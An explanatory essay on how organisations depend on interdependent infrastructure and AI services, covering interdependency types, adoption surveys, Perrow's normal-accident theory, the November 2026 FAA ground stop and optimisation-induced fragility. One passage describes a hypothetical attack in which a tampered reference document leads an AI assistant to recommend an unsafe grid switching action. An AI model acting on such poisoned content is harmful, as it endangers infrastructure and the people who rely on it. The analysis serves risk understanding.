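# Human dependence on interdependent AI infrastructure: robustness, self-correction and fragility in tightly coupled systems

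## What interdependent infrastructure is and where AI sits in it

Infrastructure is the set of systems that deliver the services most other activity relies on, including electricity, water, telecommunications, computing, payments, transport and health care. Governments call infrastructure critical when its disruption would do serious harm. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how general-purpose AI changes security in these sectors, lists public safety, economic stability, national security and essential services as the things at stake. These systems depend on one another. A power station needs fuel, a pumping station needs electricity, and both need data links to their control rooms. AI systems are now part of this infrastructure as tools that organisations rent, as software that monitors or adjusts equipment, and as a large new load on the electricity supply.

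### Dependence and its four kinds

One system depends on another when the other's state affects how well it works. Two systems are interdependent when each depends on the other, though not necessarily to the same degree. The standard treatment is a 2001 paper by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly, *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, whose examples include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and the long power crisis in California. CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives their definition in its entry *Interdependency*, along with an example from the US Department of Homeland Security in which the energy sector needs water to operate and the water sector needs energy to run its pumps and treatment works.

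Rinaldi and his co-authors distinguish four kinds of interdependency, in passages that Penn State World Campus reprints for a course on health care systems.

- Physical: each system needs a material product of the other. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the station supplies electricity that the railway needs.
- Cyber: a system needs information that arrives over a network. A freight railway that directs its wagons by computer stops when the data stop, even if track and engines are in order.
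- Geographic: several systems stand close enough together for one local event to hit them all. A bridge may carry a road, a power line and a fibre-optic cable. A fire on the bridge damages all three, although none of them needs the others in order to work.
- Logical: the link runs through something other than materials, data or location, usually through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the motorways fill up.

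Two systems can have several of these links at once. Engineers have better methods for analyzing the physical and cyber links than the others. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that analysts treat logical links as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include them in their assessments. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still considered how to apply the concept an open question. This gap matters for AI services because if one provider fails and its customers all switch to a rival, the rival's overload results from their decisions, which a map of cables would not show in advance.

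Strictly mutual dependence also seems to be rare. CIPedia cites two empirical studies of infrastructure incidents, by van Eeten and colleagues (2011) and by Luiijf and Klaver (2021), which found that it hardly ever occurs and has a weak effect where it does. The 2011 study used media reports, so it could count only links whose failures had been publicly reported. Even so, much of what people call interdependence is probably one-way dependence. This matters because a failure can return to the system where it began, and make things worse there, only if the dependence runs both ways.

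### A hospital as an example

A hypothetical hospital can help define the remaining terms. It needs electricity, a network connection, staff, and a cloud service that stores its patient records.

Coupling describes how quickly and how surely a change in one part reaches the next. Time, stocks and substitutes loosen it. The hospital is loosely coupled to the power grid because it has a generator and enough fuel to keep the wards running for 24 hours after a power cut. It is tightly coupled to the cloud service because it keeps no local copy of its patient records, so doctors lose access to prescriptions within seconds of a network fault.

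Robustness is the ability to keep working through a given kind of disturbance. This hospital is robust to a six-hour power cut but not to a three-day flood that keeps fuel lorries away. Resilience is broader and includes limiting the damage and recovering, even from events that nobody planned for. The hospital's resilience depends largely on staff who can switch to paper, postpone operations and send patients elsewhere. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes a shift towards resilience in infrastructure policy, with less emphasis on preventing risks and more on absorbing shocks, recovering and adapting.

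Redundancy means having spare parts, paths or capacity that can take over when something fails. The hospital might buy a second network line, but if both lines run through the same duct, one excavator can cut them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Self-correction means that a system automatically detects and removes a deviation. For example, a router detects that one line is dead and moves the traffic to the other.

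A cascade is a sequence in which each failure causes or hastens the next. Ruhl's *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* describes events in which the failure of one or a few parts of a networked system triggers the failure of others. In the hospital, the network failure makes records unreadable, so doctors discharge patients more slowly, beds stay full, and ambulances divert to a second hospital that was already busy. If a storm brings down the power line and the network mast in the same minute, those two failures are not a cascade, because neither caused the other.

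Cascades can also affect a single person. A column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, describes how this can happen when people secure each online account through another. A user who gives up a mobile number may later find that an email account sends its security codes to that number, and that other accounts rely on the email address for recovery. Although each safeguard is sensible on its own, together they can lock the user out of all of these accounts.

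### Three roles of AI

AI can be a service, an operator or a consumer in interdependent infrastructure, and the consequences of a failure differ between these roles.

An AI system acts as a service when it does work for other organisations over a network, as the cloud service does for the hospital. Customer support is one example. Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, reports figures from Ramp, a US financial platform that tracks payments by more than 85,000 companies. Customer-support departments accounted for 0.8% of these companies' AI spending in June 2026 and 13.3% in October, as firms introduced chatbots and automated the handling of enquiries. If the model behind such a chatbot fails, the failure affects the firm's customers, who may never have heard of the company that runs the model.

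An AI system acts as an operator when it monitors, adjusts or repairs other systems. Sharma and Pursiainen report that drones, unmanned boats and mobile robots now support the inspection and predictive maintenance of transmission towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and subsea installations. This summary of practice across several sectors mostly concerns finding faults. The evidence for direct control is thinner. They consider full automation suitable for balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, since people are too slow, but they present this as a type of task and name no grid where AI performs it. Conventional automatic controls have long worked at such speeds. The claim that AI now directly controls infrastructure is therefore an inference, at least from this literature.

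AI software that only gives advice, with no formal authority over equipment, could still determine how that equipment is operated. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to plan maintenance and sort incidents by urgency. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired engineer accepts it because it appears to follow procedure.

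AI consumes electricity and computing capacity that others also want. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, regard it as a primary driver of the current growth in data centres. They quote a 2024 McKinsey projection, now dated, that worldwide data-centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI workloads taking around 70% of capacity. For observed data, they cite Google's statement that its 2024 emissions were 51% above the 2019 level, despite efficiency gains and larger purchases of renewable power. Emissions measure AI's electricity use only indirectly, because they also reflect the company's other activities.

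One installation can fill all three roles. A data centre might draw power from a grid whose operator rents an AI assistant that runs in the same data centre. The data centre and the grid would then be interdependent in the strict sense.

### How many organisations use AI

Published adoption rates for 2026 run from below 20% to 86%, depending on whom the survey reached and what it counted as use. The most representative series for the United States comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In the final survey of that period the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

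The rate has since risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for all firms and 27.6% for health care and social assistance in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. The rate is much higher at large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to the same date and found 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21% to 24% in the size classes below 50.

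Two wording changes make the survey results harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, which produces higher figures that are not comparable with the older ones. In October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the question began referring to "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 24.2% of firms then answered yes, slightly fewer than before, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The Bureau has not explained that increase, and the small drop in yes answers is not good evidence that use declined.

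Other counts are higher because they cover different populations. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, whose index reached 56.8% in October. Ramp's customers are more digital than the average firm, as Inc. Russia points out, and payment data also miss free tools and employees' private subscriptions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

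### Use and dependence

None of these percentages measures dependence. An organisation depends on a service to the extent that it loses something when the service is withdrawn, and the speed of the loss matters as much as its size. Let s(t) be the share of normal work that a department still completes t hours after the withdrawal. The loss over a period of T hours, counted in hours of normal work, is then

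L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − s(t)) dt.

Suppose that everyone in the invented hospital uses an AI tool to draft letters, and that without it the office works at 95% of its usual pace. Over 24 hours the office loses 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours of work. A single department uses AI to sort scans by urgency at night. Without it, the department works normally for two hours, until the sorted queue is empty, and then falls to 40% of its usual pace. Over the same 24 hours it loses 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 hours. The hospital therefore depends more on the scan tool, although a survey of use would rank the letter tool first because far more people use it. The hospital also has only two hours to arrange another way to sort the scans before work slows.

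A fallback can reduce the loss even if the AI product and the number of users stay the same. If an on-call radiologist arrives after six hours and brings the department back to 90%, the loss drops to 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 18 = 4.2 hours. The formula's main weakness is that it treats every hour of work alike, even though a delayed scan can be fatal and a delayed letter is only a nuisance.

Nobody has run this experiment on the economy, so the evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% of users relied on it only to augment tasks. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the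 previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, who do not represent small firms in general. Of these businesses, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Firms that use AI this lightly could probably lose it and keep operating with some inconvenience.

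Users expect a greater loss. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses using AI thought limited access would slow their growth and 75% thought it would hurt their profits. These are predictions collected by a business lobby that opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, and slower growth is much milder than a halt in operations.

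A small group of companies may depend on AI far more than averages suggest. In Ramp's October data, the median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200 per employee per month. A firm that spends this much has presumably built its work around the service, although spending does not measure dependence. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the companies bring in 80% of the revenue that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The two developers therefore probably depend on these companies too.

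Surveys of use can also miss dependence altogether. The Microstructure paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some workers used it without their firm having formally adopted it. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved or undocumented use "shadow AI". They also describe an AI supply chain of data, model weights, software libraries, hardware and cloud providers, and warn that a compromise in it can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. A hospital could truthfully answer "no" to the Census question and still come to a standstill if the company that manages its records uses an AI model that fails.

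## Why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents that nobody foresaw

The generator loosened the hospital's coupling to the grid, but the hospital remained tightly coupled to the network because its records were in the cloud. Coupling is one of two properties that the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow used to explain large technological accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually fail badly however well people run them, because small faults combine in ways nobody predicted and the effects spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the structure of the system.

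### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's other property is the way parts interact. In a linear system, parts affect one another in the expected order, and a fault is easy to see. If a machine on an assembly line jams, for example, work piles up in front of it. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. This tends to happen where parts are close together, where operators rely on indirect measurements, and where one component does several jobs. Perrow's example is a heater that warms the gas in a tank and also draws excess heat from a reactor. If the heater fails, the tank gets too cold and the reactor too hot, and an operator may mistake these for two separate faults.

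Testing cannot easily prevent such surprises because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers who have checked every part and every pair still have all the groups of three left to check.

In Perrow's sense, a tightly coupled system leaves little time and few substitutes, and its steps must follow a fixed order. Designers have to provide its buffers in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. Complexity and coupling vary independently, which gives four combinations.

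| | Linear interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways. Central control suits them. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions. They need central and local control at once. |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices. Either form of control works. | Universities, research firms, mines. Local control suits them. |

Perrow's central argument is that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of control. A complex system needs decentralised control, because only the people closest to the equipment can investigate a fault that no manual describes, and they need freedom to try things. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to investigate and one person's improvisation can quickly disrupt everyone else's work. Staff have to carry out prepared responses at once and without argument.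 Perrow thought that an organisation running a system with both properties could not have both kinds of control, so he proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and tolerating but improving technologies such as chemical plants and aviation.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In this type of reactor, a loop of pressurised water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, called feedwater, absorbs it. At about four in the morning the main feedwater pumps stopped, probably because a crew clearing a blocked filter had let water into an air line that controlled valves. Emergency pumps started as designed, but their water could not reach the steam generators because maintenance staff had left two valves closed days earlier. A repair tag covered one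 of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed.

The following events took about 13 seconds. Pressure in the reactor loop rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had closed.

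After two minutes, other pumps automatically began to force water into the reactor. The operators throttled them back because they could see the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the loop, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But steam in the loop was pushing water into the tank while the core was running dry. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped and most later studies found no measurable harm to people nearby.

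The presidential commission blamed the accident in large part on operator error, but also criticized the training, procedures and control room. Perrow objected that throttling the pumps looks like an error only to someone who knows what was happening inside the reactor. Each fault was minor, and the plant had protection against most of them individually.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

A Berkeley research group led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow considered impossible, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and an electricity company. Their 1987 article *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* describes flight decks where young crews with high turnover launch and land aircraft in quick succession, surrounded by fuel and weapons. The formal hierarchy governs routine work, but when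 the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported a similar shift in air traffic control in 1991. When one controller's screen fills with aircraft, colleagues gather round to look for conflicts and suggest solutions.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) that a shared culture could resolve Perrow's conflict between central control and local decision-making. Training and shared stories, he argued, give staff the same assumptions, so central managers can leave decisions to people on the spot and still expect their actions to fit together.

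These studies show that an organisation can switch between central and local control, at least for a time. They are weaker evidence about what prevents accidents, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had failed.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for a case on which the two theories disagreed. The US nuclear arsenal seemed to favour the high-reliability school, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he reasoned that if this school was right, the archives should contain few serious near misses and clear signs that the military learned from them. If Perrow was right, they should contain many near misses caused by odd combinations of events.

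He found many, including one from the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm for interceptors to take off. Pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft believed that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

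In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice a few miles from Thule, Greenland, the site of a radar used to detect a Soviet missile attack. Such flights were partly meant to confirm whether the radar base still existed if it went silent. If the bomber had hit the base, commanders could have lost the radar and its backup observer together, much as they would have in a surprise attack.

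Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory predicted the record better. He added politics to the theory because units that feared blame hid or played down incidents, which kept others from learning. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The evidence leaves room for both views. The officer at Volk Field took the kind of quick local action that the Berkeley group admired, and no near miss became a catastrophe. Sagan's cases therefore give stronger support to Perrow's claim that strange interactions are common than to his claim that disaster is inevitable.

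### Problems of measurement and of definition

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, criticized the theory's basic terms in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). Perrow had placed systems on his chart by judgement, and nobody had provided a way to measure complexity or coupling. Without such a measure, an analyst can rate a system as complex because it had a strange accident, and then use the system's complexity to explain the accident.

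In 2001 Hopkins also disputed the main case, Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors warned internally that the sequence could recur at higher power with serious results, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. On this reading, some people foresaw the accident, and poor management of information let it happen.

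Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argued in 2009 that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the unfolding legs jolted a sensor and the software treated the signal as touchdown and cut the engines. The legs, sensor and software had all worked as specified, so more reliable parts or spares would not have helped. Conversely, a system that often stops but does no harm when it stops is unreliable but safe. Leveson's group also attributed much of the safety of air traffic control to deliberately loose coupling, which its designers achieved by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart.

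### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

That system came to a halt on Friday 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. The trouble followed routine work at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing a copper connection with fibre and installing a Juniper device to link old equipment to the new line. According to the FAA's account in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Older equipment became unstable, and the disturbance reached 17 of the 22 en route centres, which guide aircraft between airports. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* notes that modern networks handle far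 more traffic than this, and reports that the first symptoms appeared at the Indianapolis centre, several states away from El Dorado.

The parties disagree about the cause, and there is no final finding. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's 1 December testimony, which was based on a preliminary analysis. According to Bedford, a technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread over the backup copper line.

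L3Harris (2026) instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, denies that its product failed. According to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it and is not a router. Cisco, which makes the older routers, wrote a post-mortem that the Wall Street Journal saw. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, which carries the Journal's report, reports Cisco's view that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on devices at the edge of the network, although such devices belong at its centre. Cisco also said that L3Harris was slow to detect the problem.

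Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the contractor had configured and placed the device wrongly, which sent messages round in a loop. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he asked his department's inspector general the same day to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. The inspector general's findings should carry more weight than any of these accounts, because HPE, Cisco and L3Harris each have a commercial interest in the answer, and the FAA and Duffy's department were responsible for oversight.

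The failure, as Bedford described it, closely resembles a normal accident. Burke quotes him telling Congress that nobody noticed the design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". Duffy said of the spread from Arkansas to a Texas radar site that "we didn't think that should or would happen" (Los Angeles Times, *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

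L3Harris had put 68 similar devices into service without trouble, which gave false comfort. The planned total was more than 3,600, according to FedScoop. Suppose, for illustration, that each installation independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a flood. The chance of 68 clean installations is then 0.999⁶⁸, or about 93%, but the chance of at least one flood in 3,600 installations is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 97%. A good record early in a long programme is therefore weak evidence that rare combinations won't cause trouble later.

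Hopkins's objection applies here too, because the FAA had seen a similar failure. In November 2009 a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic, and an FAA report found that the system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed, according to the Wall Street Journal. The agency then introduced safeguards for network changes, but Bedford now doubts that they worked, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. The failed attempt in October was a further warning. People knew that a badly configured router could disrupt the whole network and that this installation was going wrong, even if nobody predicted this exact combination.

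The response illustrates Perrow's conflict over control. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* puts the first instability at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time and the order to stop departures at about 3:54 p.m., so one central decision limited the danger within about 18 minutes. Finding the source took hours and, according to the Journal, the help of an FAA employee who pointed to the Arkansas site. L3Harris then blocked traffic from El Dorado and from the Texas site, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

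The ground stop also illustrates Leveson's distinction, since the network failed but the airspace stayed safe. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. The spacing between aircraft and their fuel reserves gave controllers and pilots time to do this.

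Airline schedules had much less slack. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but cautioned that the ground stop did not cause them all. The tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132. The FAA's figure is broader, and smaller operators probably account for most of the gap. An aircraft that misses one flight also misses the next ones, as an aviation consultant explains in The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that airlines still cancelled more than 6,600 of 41,000 flights on Saturday, when the network was running again.

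### Extending the theory to AI

The ground stop is evidence about ordinary network equipment. AI "doesn't appear to be to blame", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, and it has no role in any of the competing accounts.

Writers have applied Perrow's theory to AI for years. As early as 2018, Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* that AI systems would be prone to such accidents because people cannot easily see how the systems reach their outputs and because competition encourages hasty deployment. He based this prediction on the properties of the technology and on experience with older technologies.

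*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, examines what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. In one of its demonstrations, language models rewrote news articles in a chain, each working from the previous version, and the articles became less accurate. This is an interaction effect, but a chain is a linear system in Perrow's sense, and nothing depended on the result. The hypothetical case by Thapa and colleagues, in which a tampered document leads to an unsafe switching action on a power grid, is closer to a normal accident.

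Applying Perrow's theory to AI in infrastructure is thus still an inference, though a reasonable one. A model that serves thousands of organisations resembles the heater with two jobs, because one fault can cause problems in several places that seem unrelated. Coupling tightens when a company removes the person who used to check the model's output before it took effect, because the check also created a delay. An office where staff read every AI draft before sending it remains loosely coupled, whatever the model does.

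AI might also make hidden interactions easier to see. L3Harris has promised better monitoring of its network, and software that recognised an unusual flood within minutes could have shortened the ground stop considerably. Perrow would have pointed out that a monitoring system is one more part that can interact with the rest, especially if it can disconnect sites on its own.

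## How optimisation makes a system robust to expected shocks and fragile to others

Engineers who build a monitoring system must divide limited resources among the faults it could detect. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle modelled such choices mathematically in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They argued that sensible choices produce systems that cope very well with the disturbances their designers expected and badly with others. Perrow had blamed accidents on a system's structure, whereas Carlson and Doyle traced some of the danger to how designers distribute safeguards. Researchers studying networks, automatic control and banking have found similar trade-offs under quite different assumptions.

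### The forest and its firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle used a simplified forest as their example, a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burnt the whole connected patch. The forester wants the highest possible yield, meaning the average share of cells that still hold trees after one spark.

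If the forester plants at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond it, one connected mass of trees extends across the grid, and a single spark can destroy much of the forest. Designed planting yields far more. Carlson and Doyle simulated this on a grid of 32 by 32 cells in which most sparks fell towards one corner. A program added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest with lines of empty cells that worked as firebreaks. Most of the firebreaks stood near the dangerous corner and divided it into small patches, while large patches remained where sparks were rare. The yield exceeded 0.9.

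The designed forest has weaknesses that a random one lacks. If a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread to the next patch. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because a spark is most likely to land in a large patch. In a random forest, one extra tree rarely matters, and where the sparks fall makes no difference on average. The forester can make the designed forest less fragile by planting less densely, but this reduces the yield.

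Carlson and Doyle wrote that their model forest was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They still saw the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router or a line but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The same reasoning works without a map. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a designer who lists the events that can happen and divides a fixed budget of protection among them. Event i has probability pᵢ, receives protection rᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ. Apart from some constants, the designer minimises the average loss

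Σ pᵢ lᵢ, where lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b) and Σ rᵢ = R.

The number b describes how strongly protection reduces the loss. In a long, narrow strip of forest, doubling the number of firebreaks halves the length of each patch, so b = 1. In a square forest, doubling the firebreaks in both directions cuts each patch to a quarter of its area, so b = 2.

At the best division, the designer gains nothing by moving a little protection from one event to another. An extra unit of protection against event i lowers the average loss by b·pᵢ·rᵢ^(−(1+b)), so this quantity must be the same for every event. It follows that

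rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) and lᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(−b/(1+b)).

Rare events therefore receive less protection and cause larger losses when they happen.

Suppose that b = 1, the budget is 1, and the designer believes that 99% of failures will be of a common type and 1% of a rare type. The designer then divides the budget in the ratio √0.99 to √0.01, so protection against the common type gets about 0.909 and protection against the rare type 0.091. The table compares this design with an even split.

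| | Loss from a common failure | Loss from a rare failure | Average loss if 1% of failures are rare | Average loss if 20% are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised design | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 3.07 |
| Even split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The optimised design is clearly better if the designer's estimate of 1% is right, and it stays better until the rare type makes up about 9% of failures. At 20%, it is clearly worse. Optimising for the correct figure would also have worked, since a designer who knew that the rare type made up 20% of failures would give it a third of the budget and lose only 1.80 on average. But rare events leave few data. If the rare type makes up 1% of failures, someone who reviews 100 past failures has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no example of it, and might leave it out of the plan.

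The model assumes that the designer can list every event, that protection works equally well against all of them, and that only the average loss matters. A hospital may care more about the worst case. In this example, the even split gives the smallest possible worst loss, but it raises the average loss by 0.80 if the original estimate was right.

*Re-inventing Willis* criticises a further claim, that optimisation explains why failure sizes so often follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to derive this result. The objection weakens their account of the statistics of wildfires or blackouts. The conclusion about rare events still holds because it requires only diminishing returns. If each further unit of protection helps less than the one before, the best plan gives less protection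 to the rarer of two otherwise similar events.

The model is not specific to AI. A company that used an AI system to assign spare capacity to minimise average losses should expect this pattern, but a human planner with the same figures and goal would produce it too. AI could make the fragility worse by helping companies trim their reserves closer to expected needs. It could also reduce the fragility by detecting sooner that the probabilities have changed. Both effects are inferences, and the model doesn't show which is larger.

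### Networks with hubs

The damage from losing part of a network depends on how many other parts rely on it for their connections. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links join nodes at random, so most nodes have about four links. The other grows node by node, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces what physicists call a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have a great many links and the large majority of nodes have very few.

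The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left distances in the scale-free network unchanged, because nearly all the nodes chosen this way had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links, the hubs, doubled the distances. When the researchers continued in this order, the network broke into small fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes. The random network held together until it had lost about 28%, and how the researchers chose the nodes made little difference. Hubs are an advantage in normal times, since distances were shorter in the scale-free network before it was damaged.

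Albert and colleagues then tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing one organisation's network. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not affect the distances between the rest, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled those distances. Removing about 3% in this targeted way broke the network into disconnected pieces.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) objected in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that engineers do not connect the Internet's routers in this way. The number of links each router has does not determine the network's layout. To show this, they drew several small networks with identical lists of links per router. One had its best-connected routers in the centre. Another, modelled on Abilene, an academic network that joined routers in 11 US cities, had them at the edge, where they collected traffic from many users with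 slow connections.

The Abilene layout makes technical and economic sense. A router can process only a limited amount of traffic per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so engineers merge traffic locally before sending it across the country. Doyle and colleagues calculated that the Abilene-like network could carry about 576 gigabits per second, and the network with central hubs about 5. When they deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the most harm, the hub network was as fragile as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network was robust because losing a busy router at the edge cut off only that router's local users. Even after substantial damage, it performed better than the intact hub network.

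The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the Internet map that Albert and colleagues used shows organisations, while the objection concerns routers. An organisation's network can disappear from the Internet with all its cables intact. *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021) points out that a routing mistake can damage connections between organisations without damaging the underlying equipment. The same survey describes the Internet as scale-free at both the organisation and router levels, but considers a model of the kind that Doyle's group proposed suitable for routers. These positions are consistent because a router can have many links without being essential. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* likewise distinguishes nodes with many links from hubs that hold a network together.

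Doyle and colleagues saw the Internet's protocols, the common rules by which machines exchange data, as its main weakness. These rules let traffic flow around a component that stops working, but give much less protection against one that "fails on", meaning that it keeps running and does harm. Computer worms and denial-of-service attacks work this way, using the mechanisms that normally keep the network running. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) draws a parallel with living things, which can withstand large changes in their surroundings but die when a pathogen damages the mechanism that regulates their response. The US ground stop of November 2026 also fits the "fails on" pattern, since a dead device would probably have caused much less trouble than the flood of connection attempts that the FAA reported.

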